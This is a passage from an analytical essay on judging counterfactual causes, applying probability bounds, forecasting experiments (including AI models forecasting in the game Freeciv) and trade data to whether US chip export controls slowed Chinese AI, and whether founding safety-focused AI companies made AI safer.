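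| Kind of attempt | With the strategy | Without it | Number in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy makes the difference | Succeeds | Fails | 60 − *b* |
| Succeeds either way | Succeeds | Succeeds | *b* |
| Strategy does harm | Fails | Succeeds | 40 − *b* |
| Fails either way | Fails | Fails | *b* |

The top two rows add up to 60, the number of successes with the strategy. The middle two add up to 40, the number without it. The last row is the rest of the 100, which is also *b*.

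The strategy was necessary in 60 − *b* of its 60 successes, so the probability of necessity is (60 − *b*)/60. No row can contain fewer than zero attempts, so *b* must lie between 0 and 40. If *b* is 40, the strategy never did harm, and it was necessary in 20 of the 60 successes, or one third. If *b* is 0, it was necessary in all 60, but it also ruined 40 attempts that would have succeeded without it. The experiment would produce the same results in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

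In general, if *p* is the success rate with the strategy and *q* the rate without it, then

max(0, *p* − *q*)/*p* ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*)/*p*.

The range of 58% to 100% for the patient in the heart-drug trial comes from the same formula. The formula also applies to a strategy that lowers the success rate overall. If the success rate is 60% with the strategy and 70% without it, the lower limit is zero, but the upper limit is 0.3/0.6, so up to half of the strategy's successes might still have depended on it.

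To get a single number, we have to assume that the strategy never turns a success into a failure. The probability of necessity is then exactly (*p* − *q*)/*p*, or one third in the first example. This assumption may be reasonable for a vaccine with no serious side effects, but it is harder to believe for an embargo, which can push a rival into building its own industry.

Tian and Pearl also showed that extra data can narrow the range. Suppose that when governments choose for themselves, 50 of 100 adopt the strategy and 40 of those succeed, while 35 of the other 50 succeed without it. The experiment showed that if none of the 100 had used the strategy, 40 would have succeeded. The non-adopters account for 35 of those, so only five of the adopters would have succeeded without the strategy. At least 35 of the adopters' 40 successes therefore depended on it, and the probability of necessity is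 between 87.5% and 100%.

The range narrows so much because these governments knew when the strategy would suit them. Their selective use of it makes ordinary comparisons misleading, but becomes informative when there is an experiment to compare it with. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a way to narrow such ranges further using partial knowledge of how causes are connected.

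Without such data, an evaluator who says there is a 70% chance that a strategy was necessary is relying on judgements about the particular case.

### How experts judge alternatives

In a 2001 paper, *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied how specialists in world politics think about events such as the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and came close to war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets agreed to remove them.

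The experts estimated how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent ending had been at successive points in the crisis. Some treated "a more violent ending" as a single possibility. Others first divided it by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean, how many people it killed, and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The experts who divided it gave violent endings a higher total probability.

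Listing the ways a crisis could have gone wrong could improve experts' judgments, because people who know it ended peacefully may forget how many there were. But it can also lead to impossible answers. Suppose an expert gives peace an 80% chance and violence 20%, then divides violence into four kinds and gives each 10%, bringing the total to 120%. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts could end up assigning too much probability to too many scenarios, and that those who were more comfortable with open questions were more prone to this.

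Experts who preferred settled explanations had the opposite problem. The more they trusted a general law, such as "nuclear weapons deter war", the more readily they dismissed suggestions that events had nearly gone another way. Near misses, such as the downing of an American spy plane over Cuba on 27 October, were less likely to change their minds.

An evaluator can guard against both errors by splitting the actual outcome into scenarios as detailed as those for the alternatives and making all the probabilities add up to 100%. A peaceful end to the missile crisis, for example, could also have happened in several ways, including a public exchange of missile bases or a settlement through the United Nations. This makes the estimates consistent, though they may still be wrong.

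Some researchers have settled for measuring consistency. For *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (2021), Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock interviewed 15 experts and read many more, then sorted American opinion about China into four schools. They estimated the probability each school would assign to each of five possible futures, and how those 20 forecasts would change if the past had differed in one of four ways.

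The changes were mostly small. For the school most worried about China, the chance that China would lash out militarily within ten years was 39%, and it would have been 32% if Taiwan had spent more on preparing its defences. None of the 80 revised forecasts changed a future from likely to unlikely. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that some supposed turning points in relations with China may not have mattered much.

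But the three researchers supplied the numbers themselves, based on what experts had said and written. They also acknowledge that the method measures what people believe about the past and can't show what would have happened. If a whole school of experts wrongly thinks an event was unimportant, the method will reproduce their mistake.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, favour another substitute, reciprocal scoring, which rates skilled forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers. This gives the forecasters a reason to think carefully about questions that nobody can score directly. But if they share a blind spot, they can predict each other perfectly and all be wrong.

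### Scoring judgements in worlds that can be rerun

Computer games offer a way to check judgements about what would have happened otherwise, because someone can save the game, change one thing, play on and see what happens. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, used this idea in a programme called Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS). It did so because organisations constantly draw lessons from claims about what would have worked, but few researchers had measured how often those claims are right.

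One of the simulations was the strategy game *Civilization V*, in which players build rival civilisations over thousands of years. Tetlock, who took part in FOCUS, said in the *Fireside Chat* that the game has much of what makes real history hard to understand. It is complex, chance plays a part, and early events shape later ones.

The published results give little detail. IARPA says that hundreds of people made predictions and that the programme helped analysts answer "what if" questions correctly, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. Scoblic and colleagues say, also without giving figures, that research in simulated worlds supported the view that top forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (2021), by another team, McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, describes a method for generating and comparing hypotheses,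 with a different version for each of five sets of challenges.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports numerical results from teams of three, each trained on one of five simulations, including the board game *Stratego* and the card game *Hanabi*. Each team spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about three changes to a game's history. Members studied what had really happened, listed at least five causes and made forecasts, then discussed their disagreements and revised the forecasts.

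The researchers compared ten ways of combining the members' answers with a simple average. Counting each person's first forecast as well as the revised one worked best, lowering the error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to people who had followed the procedure closely lowered it by 0.0052, but giving more weight to those whose teammates had most confidence in them raised it by 0.0034.

Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about what actually happened also made the answers slightly worse, by 0.0019. Knowing the real history well may therefore be a different skill from judging an alternative one. But the differences are tiny, and the best of ten methods will look good partly by luck. The differences also show only how the methods compare, not whether any team was accurate enough to be useful.

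In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested AI models in Freeciv, a free game similar to *Civilization*. The models received a report on the first 60 turns, with tables of each civilisation's cities, technologies and treasury, then forecast what would happen up to 210 turns later. For "what if" questions, the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing in the copy, and let it run. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury.

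All nine models in the main comparison forecast the changed game better when they were told about the change. The average gain ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. So the models could usually predict something about the direction of the change's effects.

A check on a tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. The check used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.169 on ordinary questions, 0.165 when the question included an "if" that changed nothing, and 0.360 when the "if" was the switch to a republic. Adding an "if" therefore didn't by itself make the forecasts worse, but the forecasts for the changed world were worse than always answering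 50%.

These results are compatible, because a forecast can be better than one that ignores the change and still be poor. Lee and colleagues call the "what if" tests demonstrations, and the tests covered only two changes. All ten models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. There is no human score on the "what if" tests, because the ten people in a pilot study answered only ordinary questions. On those, their average forecast did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

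### From games to real history

The models in Freeciv worked forward from turn 60 without information about how the original game had ended, while a historian usually knows what happened. That knowledge can help the historian decide what to include in the imagined world. A drought that ruined a country's harvest, for example, would probably have done so whether or not the country had signed a treaty that spring, so the historian can include it. But the same knowledge can also cause hindsight bias. The FOCUS teams were closer to the historian's position because they studied the real course of the game first.

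A single rerun also mixes the effect of the change with luck. If a civilisation becomes a republic and then loses a war, it might have lost because of an unlucky battle. Lee and colleagues suggest running each world many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often each outcome occurs.

The larger doubt is whether skill in a game carries over to real events. Tetlock called assuming that it does a "leap of faith". Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow them, so a player can learn how the game world works by playing repeatedly. Real governments change their behaviour when they see what a rival is doing, and nobody can read the rules they follow.

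There is some evidence that skill at ordinary forecasts carries over from Freeciv to real events. The rankings of 30 AI models in the two settings had a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.63 for Freeciv forecasts 30 turns ahead, fell to 0.17 at 150 turns and rose to 0.48 at 210. Nobody can make the same comparison for counterfactual forecasts, because there are no true real-world answers to check them against.

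Tetlock proposes testing whether people trained in simulated worlds later make better conditional forecasts about the real one. Before a government decides on sanctions, for example, an analyst could forecast the chance of war if it imposes them and the chance if it doesn't. The forecast for the option the government chooses can then be scored.

Even a good forecasting score would leave some doubt, because governments may tend to impose sanctions when they already expect trouble. An analyst who had noticed this pattern would accurately forecast what follows sanctions, but could still be wrong about what would have happened if the same government had not imposed them.

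## Did US chip export controls slow Chinese AI, and did that help?

In 2018 American officials began urging the Dutch government to stop ASML, a Dutch company, from selling an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Only ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips and cost more than $100 million each. The Dutch blocked the sale. According to AI Frontiers, China would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019.

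The United States then added its own controls. In June 2020 it restricted high-technology exports for military use in China. In August 2022 it began requiring licences for Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, the A100 and H100, and in October it extended the controls to many other advanced chips and chipmaking tools, including some made abroad with American technology. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it had modified to stay just within the new limits, but the United States restricted those too in 2023. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, saying of any chip redesigned to stay under a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Japan and the Netherlands also restricted exports of some chipmaking tools in 2023.

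Donald Trump's second administration loosened the controls by allowing Nvidia to sell China the H20 and later the H200, and arranged for the government to share the revenue (Asia Society). But in November 2026 it closed a large loophole that had let Chinese companies use American chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries' data centres. Under a rule in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

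Anyone who says these controls made AI safer is making four claims: that fewer chips and chipmaking tools reached China, that Chinese developers therefore had less computing power, that this delayed their models, and that the delay made AI safer.

### Did fewer chips and tools reach China?

The lithography machines are the clearest case, because only a small change to history would have let SMIC get one. SMIC wanted a machine and ASML would have sold it, but the Dutch government stopped the sale under American pressure.

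It is harder to say what SMIC would have done with the machine. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would probably have bought many more, the Chinese government would have given it more money, and the company would have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. That is plausible, but each step adds uncertainty. Intel has these machines and still trails TSMC, so owning them doesn't guarantee success.

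For the later controls, there are trade statistics. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied monthly exports of 32 kinds of chips, chipmaking equipment and related goods between January 2017 and August 2024. The exporters were the United States, the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. They used an extended form of difference-in-differences, the method of comparing changes in affected and unaffected groups:

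effect = (change in controlled goods sold to China − change in the same goods sold elsewhere) − (change in uncontrolled goods sold to China − change in those goods sold elsewhere).

The first bracket removes worldwide changes in demand for the controlled goods, such as a global chip shortage. Subtracting the second removes anything that affected all semiconductor trade with China, such as a Chinese recession.

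| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21.6% |
| Equipment from the United States | No significant change |
| Chips from the other exporters | No significant change on average |
| Equipment from the other exporters | +66.2% |

The estimated fall in American chip exports is uncertain, with a margin of error from a 39% drop to no change. Another method gave a more precise estimate of a 36% drop. American chip exports to China had also started falling in the second half of 2021, about a year before the main controls.

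The statistics are also too coarse to show what happened to AI chips. One product code covers processors for everything from washing machines to supercomputers, so sales of the most advanced could have collapsed while the total fell by only a fifth. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and a chip shipped directly from TSMC's factory to China counts as a Taiwanese export. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by an estimated 25.8%, and its equipment exports by an estimated 37.7%. Taiwan was the only one of the other exporters whose sales to China fell significantly in both categories.

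Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, with increases of 139% from the European Union and 65% from Japan. Chinese chipmakers may simply have replaced American suppliers, which would suggest that the controls failed. Or they may have been stockpiling machines because they expected Europe and Japan to impose restrictions too. The timing fits stockpiling, because the rise was 28% after the controls of October 2022 and 74% after those of November 2023, by which time the Dutch and Japanese governments were tightening their own rules. If companies were mainly stockpiling, their purchases should later have dropped below normal, but the data end too soon to show whether they did.

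A third possibility is that China would have bought many of these machines anyway. Its main chip investment fund had spent about $20 billion in its first phase and added $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019. Bonnet and colleagues partly tested this possibility by allowing for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of similar products, which reduced the estimated increase from 66% to about 37%. Some of the rise was therefore probably part of a general Chinese building boom, but some seems to be a response to the controls.

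The controls very probably kept the most advanced chipmaking tools out of China, even though its total equipment purchases grew. The Netherlands never let China have extreme ultraviolet machines, and Chinese customers reportedly bought more of the older types that ASML could still sell them. The increase in purchases therefore doesn't necessarily mean that China could make better chips.

The United States also restricts particular companies by putting them on its Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence, which is usually refused, to sell them American goods. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared listed Chinese companies with similar ones that were never listed or were listed later. Listing reduced revenue by an estimated 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, which measures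 whether a company can meet its debts, so listed companies seem to have shrunk without being pushed towards bankruptcy.

But only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies had enough financial data to study. Each needed at least three years of figures after its listing, so the study leaves out companies that closed or stopped reporting soon afterwards. That makes the solvency result less informative.

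The effect on listed companies may also differ from the effect on China as a whole. If a listed company's customers move to an unlisted Chinese rival, the rival's gain offsets the listed company's loss. Comparing the two would then exaggerate the damage to the listed company, because the rival has gained from the listing. Albertson and colleagues also couldn't tell whether listed companies had set up new companies to get around the restrictions.

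### Did Chinese developers have less computing power?

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train AI models and run them for customers. China makes few advanced AI chips itself. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, testified that Huawei would make only 200,000 in 2025, according to AI Frontiers. In 2024 China legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips. Until that year Huawei also illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through a shell company.

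Import figures understate how much compute Chinese developers have because they leave out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Renting was important to at least one leading developer, Moonshot in Beijing. Cornelißen cites a report by the technology publication The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing its Kimi K3 model.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more compute the United States has than Chinese companies can use, counting what they rent. It then models two policies. Under a "transactional" approach, Chinese companies could rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the United States would close off renting and smuggling and cancel licences for the H200. With strict enforcement the gap would double, from 6 times to 12 times, in 2027. By 2030 it would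 depend heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production:

| American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute in 2030 | Chinese production expands slowly | Chinese production expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

In this model, if China's chip production expands slowly, strict enforcement would leave Chinese companies with about 70% less compute in 2030 than they would have under the other policy. If production expands quickly, they would have 40% less. Both figures assume that the United States has the same amount of compute under either policy.

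These results come from a model rather than measurements, and Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy is a muddle between the two. The model also compares two future policies. Estimating the effect of the controls so far would require an estimate of how much compute Chinese companies would have today without them. Part of today's gap would surely exist anyway, because American companies have spent so heavily on data centres.

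China's own decisions have also affected its chip supply. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that in January 2026 the Chinese government told its agents to block imports of the H200, and that by April, according to Lutnick, Nvidia had not sold any there. If a Chinese developer ran short of chips that spring, Beijing was partly responsible. The earlier American controls may still be an indirect cause, if they persuaded Beijing that depending on American chips was dangerous.

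AI Frontiers mentions press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, many of them in data centres run badly by state-owned companies. Idle chips in a provincial data centre may be of little use to a company that needs thousands networked together in one place, so a country's best developers can have too few chips while others go unused.

Leading Chinese AI developers say the controls have left them short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His complaint doesn't show how large the shortage was, but it would be odd to name chips rather than money if chips were easy to get. DeepSeek also had to limit customers' access to its R1 model after releasing it in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. The controls therefore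 probably left leading Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have had, though nobody has a good estimate of how much less.

### Did Chinese models come later?

Test scores suggest that any delay was small. In mid-2025, AI Frontiers judged American and Chinese models to be fairly evenly matched. A year later, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described major Chinese advances that had put American companies under more pressure. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which the American news site Axios called just about as good as American technology, according to an article in a Chinese state newspaper, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026).

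A narrow gap between US and Chinese models is weak evidence that the controls had no effect, because we don't know how wide the gap would have been without them. If Chinese models trail by a few months, they might have trailed by just as much without the controls, or they might have been level or even ahead.

The best-known Chinese successes also depended on American chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and Moonshot rented Nvidia chips abroad for K3. These models show that the controls had gaps, but they are poor evidence of what Chinese developers could achieve if the gaps were closed.

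Another way to save compute is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer who distils can get some of the benefit of a rival's expensive training without paying for it. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the American AI company Anthropic called for tighter export controls and said that Chinese competitors were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from tighter controls. But if its claim is right, the test scores hide part of the effect of a compute shortage, because distillation partly makes up for the missing compute.

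The controls may have limited how widely Chinese companies can offer their models more than how good those models are. A company with a limited stock of chips can train an excellent model but lack enough chips to serve millions of customers, as apparently happened to DeepSeek. But AI Frontiers found no clear sign by mid-2025 that chip shortages were holding back AI use in China.

### What caused the delays of November 2026?

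Better evidence of delay came in late November 2026, when Reuters reported problems at two Chinese developers. Z.AI had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not finished training it. Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. The report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relied on anonymous sources.

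American policy had just changed, and the new chip rule could explain the delay. But two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had also made their models harder to distil. Those safeguards are a confounder because they could cause the same delay.

A cause must come before its effect. This is a hoop test, meaning that a hypothesis must pass it to remain plausible. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, and Z.AI was already about to miss its November date with training incomplete. A single week of restrictions can hardly explain that, so the new rule fails the test unless data centres had started turning Z.AI away in anticipation. The older chip controls pass because they had been in force for years, but so does the possibility that Z.AI's schedule was too optimistic.

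The distillation safeguards pass too, and one source said they contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. This testimony is close to a smoking gun, the kind of evidence that strongly supports a hypothesis when found, because a company would be embarrassed to admit that it depended on a competitor's answers. Suppose an insider would say this 20% of the time if it were true and 4% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which raises a 50% probability to 83%. However, the source is anonymous and said only that the safeguards were partly to blame.

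Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models once OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). This also suggests that the safeguards worked, since Moonshot would otherwise have had little reason to switch. But the switch may have made up for some of what Moonshot had lost.

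The report contains forecasts of the new chip rule's effects, not observations of them. A source said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot was looking for more computing power to rent in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, which shows it took the threat seriously. A smoking gun would be a record of a data centre cancelling Moonshot's lease, followed by a message from its engineers pausing a training run.

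The forecasts can at least be checked against the release date of Kimi K4. Its predecessor, K3, came out in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due around January 2027. Constantin reports that a complete loss of computing power abroad would delay it until about mid-2027. If K4 appears in January, the rule cannot have had the effect that Moonshot feared, but a June release would not prove that the rule caused the delay, because the distillation safeguards could also have caused it.

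Comparing the two companies might help to separate the causes. Moonshot rents most of its computing power abroad, while Z.AI has switched on part of its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. If the chip rule matters most, Moonshot's delay should be longer. But with only two companies, Moonshot would have roughly a 50% chance of the longer delay even if the rule did nothing, so a longer delay at Moonshot could at most double the odds that the rule was responsible.

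The two causes may also work together. A company with few chips has more reason to distil, so the safeguards hurt it more than they would a company with plenty. Removing either cause might then remove most of the delay, so adding their separate effects would count some of the delay twice.

Other Chinese companies also had trouble that month. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent announced a delay to its next model and that Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. Companies don't like to give investors bad news, so the slowdowns are probably real. An outside analyst blamed them on the chip controls, which is weaker evidence than an explanation from the companies' own records.

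It's unclear how much these delays matter. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times larger. If so, a late GLM-5.5 may set Z.AI back less than the missed date suggests.

Chip shortages probably slowed some Chinese models, but nobody can yet say by how many months. There is better evidence that barriers to distillation delayed GLM-5.5 than that chip shortages did.

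### Chinese chips and open models

Controls can also speed up the chip development they are meant to slow. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that they made China redouble its subsidised chip development, which might lead to technology that overtakes today's best. Some evidence fits this. According to Eye on China, Chinese suppliers met less than 10% of the country's demand for AI chips in 2020 and 41% in 2025. Studies cited by Albertson and colleagues found that Chinese companies did more research and filed more patents after the United States restricted them. One estimated that companies exposed to a 2007 rule on exports with military uses raised their research spending by about half.

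But China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls. Made in China 2025, a government plan from 2015, set a target of meeting 70% of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2025. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, but also made it harder for Chinese factories to produce good ones. The net effect on the industry could be positive or negative, and may switch as factories learn to do without foreign machines.

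A rising share of domestically made chips can also be misleading. Suppose a country makes 10 AI chips a year and imports 90. Controls cut its imports to 29, and its own factories double their output to 20. The domestic share rises from 10% to 41%, but the total supply falls from 100 chips to 49. To learn whether the controls backfired, an analyst has to look at how many chips China has and how good they are, as well as who made them.

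The controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to release open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked at how often software developers made their own copies of projects related to language models on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Around major American policy announcements, copying of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 per week for projects associated with the United States.

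This is an association, and it has other possible explanations. Chinese government policy was already promoting open-source software in 2021, before the main chip controls. Open models attract foreign customers and outside programmers who improve them, so a company might release one even if it had all the chips it wanted. Interest in language models was also growing quickly throughout the period, perhaps faster in China. Jin and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with a response to American restrictions.

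If the controls did contribute, they have increased Chinese influence through open models and limited it through hardware. Researchers in the United States and China now use Chinese open models at similar rates. Chinese hardware has hardly spread abroad. By mid-2025, AI Frontiers could find only one announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips outside China, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later withdrew the announcement.

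### The Cold War controls

The closest historical comparison is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies used it from about 1949 to 1994 to limit sales to the Soviet Union and other communist countries. It restricted types of goods, such as advanced electronics and missile parts, based on their destination.

Soviet computers fell years behind American ones during that time. This is consistent with technology controls working, but central planning might have caused the Soviet Union to fall behind even without them. Soviet factories had little reason to please their customers, and at the end of the 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's computers rather than develop Soviet designs further.

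The best-known breach of the rules is just as hard to interpret. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg secretly supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and computer controls for shaping submarine propellers. American officials said this had made Soviet submarines much quieter. But the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, and Soviet spies had already revealed how easily the American navy could hear the submarines.

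CoCom is more useful for understanding how to run controls than for predicting their effect. Under CoCom, allies agreed to restrict the same goods. The American controls of 2022 began without such an agreement, and Europe and Japan sold China far more equipment over the next two years. China also buys, makes and sells chips on a far larger scale than the Soviet Union ever did, so foreign companies have more to lose from a ban and China has more ways to replace what it cannot buy.

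### Would a delay make AI safer?

The American government presents the controls more as a way to protect national security than as a way to prevent AI accidents. In its announcement of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) said the rule would stop foreign companies from getting around restrictions meant to protect national security. The controls could achieve that without affecting whether advanced AI is safe.

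Supporters also argue that the controls improve safety, because slowing China would let everyone be more careful. Developers already use AI to help build the next generation of models. Rhodium Group describes the view of Anthropic and others that this process may soon speed up sharply and give whoever is ahead a decisive lead. If the resulting systems are dangerous, American companies should slow down and test them, but they can't risk that if China is about to overtake them.

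Critics dispute several steps. A company with a longer lead may use it to build more powerful systems sooner rather than to work on safety. Chinese developers who have fallen behind may skip tests to catch up. Controls can also make the two governments less willing to agree on safety rules, though supporters reply that the United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for an agreement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions how useful they would be in such a deal, and predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI.

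Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang has made a different case against tighter controls. According to Rhodium Group, Huang and like-minded people in the industry see AI improving AI as a normal step in the technology's development. They say restrictions speed up China's independence, and that selling China chips would keep it reliant on the United States. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

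The disagreement depends partly on how much of any added lead American companies spend on extra safety work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controls add six months to the American lead and the leading companies spend two of them on that work. If each month of it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, the benefit is 0.6 points. If rushed work in China and worse relations between the governments raise the chance by 0.4 points, the controls still reduce the risk by 0.2 points overall. But if the companies spend only one month on safety, the benefit is 0.3 points and the controls increase the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

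Nobody has measured these quantities, and it is too early to observe the final outcome. But an evaluator could check whether American companies test their models for longer when their lead grows. If they don't, the main argument that delaying Chinese AI makes AI safer is much weaker, however well the controls work.

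## Did founding safety-focused AI companies make AI safer?

Supporters of chip controls hope that American developers will use a longer lead to work on safety. Founders of three leading developers, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, said that developing AI safely was a main reason for starting their companies.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The following year, Legg told an interviewer that AI was the greatest risk of the century. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made Google agree to set up an ethics board. They seem to have thought AI would be safer if careful people built it first and kept some say over its use.

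OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free from the need to make money. Earlier that year Sam Altman had written to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to success before it did, and to help that project instead.

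Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the most explicit causal claim, that a careful company could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Other companies could adopt its safety techniques, and its good practices would attract talented people, which would push rivals to adopt similar practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic's recruits are asked to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei reports that rivals nearly always take more interest in a practice after a few people tell them this.

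Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. So the strategy has a drawback even on the founders' own theory.

### Three companies, one chain of reactions

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic aren't three independent trials of the same strategy, because the earlier companies influenced the later ones. OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders were reacting to OpenAI. If nobody had founded DeepMind, the other two might not exist. People also took ideas from one company to another. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there arguing for larger language models.

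So the companies' effects don't simply add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10% with none of the three, 13% with DeepMind alone, 17% with DeepMind and OpenAI, and 15% with all three. Founding Anthropic then lowered the risk by two points, although the three companies together raised it by five. Someone could therefore be glad Anthropic exists and still wish nobody had founded DeepMind.

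### Safer than what?

Amodei compares the present with a world without Anthropic. In that world, OpenAI and Google would presumably have more of the customers, money and researchers. Some critics think that world would be safer, because governments can regulate two companies more easily than three. Defenders reply that OpenAI and Google would be under less pressure to be careful.

Other defenders assume that a less careful company would have taken Anthropic's place. That assumption makes Anthropic look better, but it holds only if a rival would have entered the market *because* Anthropic was missing. xAI can't be that rival, since Musk founded it in 2023 even though Anthropic existed. Money from investors who cared about safety was probably easy to replace, and one early investor has said that Anthropic would have raised as much without them. The founders were harder to replace, because few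 other people in 2021 had trained a model as large as OpenAI's GPT-3.

The most demanding baseline is what Anthropic's founders could have done elsewhere. They might have stayed at OpenAI and argued for caution, advised a government, or campaigned against building advanced AI at all. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (published as So8res, 2026) that people who build superintelligence because they think they can do it more safely than others have an even greater duty to change the circumstances that put them in that position. On this view, Anthropic has to have done more good than its founders could have done as campaigners or officials.

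People who compare Anthropic with OpenAI use none of these baselines. In the mostly critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. That is a reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI today, but it doesn't show that founding Anthropic made AI safer, because OpenAI might have behaved differently without Anthropic as a competitor.

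### Did these companies speed AI up?

The argument that founding safety-focused companies made AI safer starts with OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2019 and 2020. At the time, researchers considered a model large if they trained it on a few dozen chips, according to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer. Many colleagues doubted this would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually.

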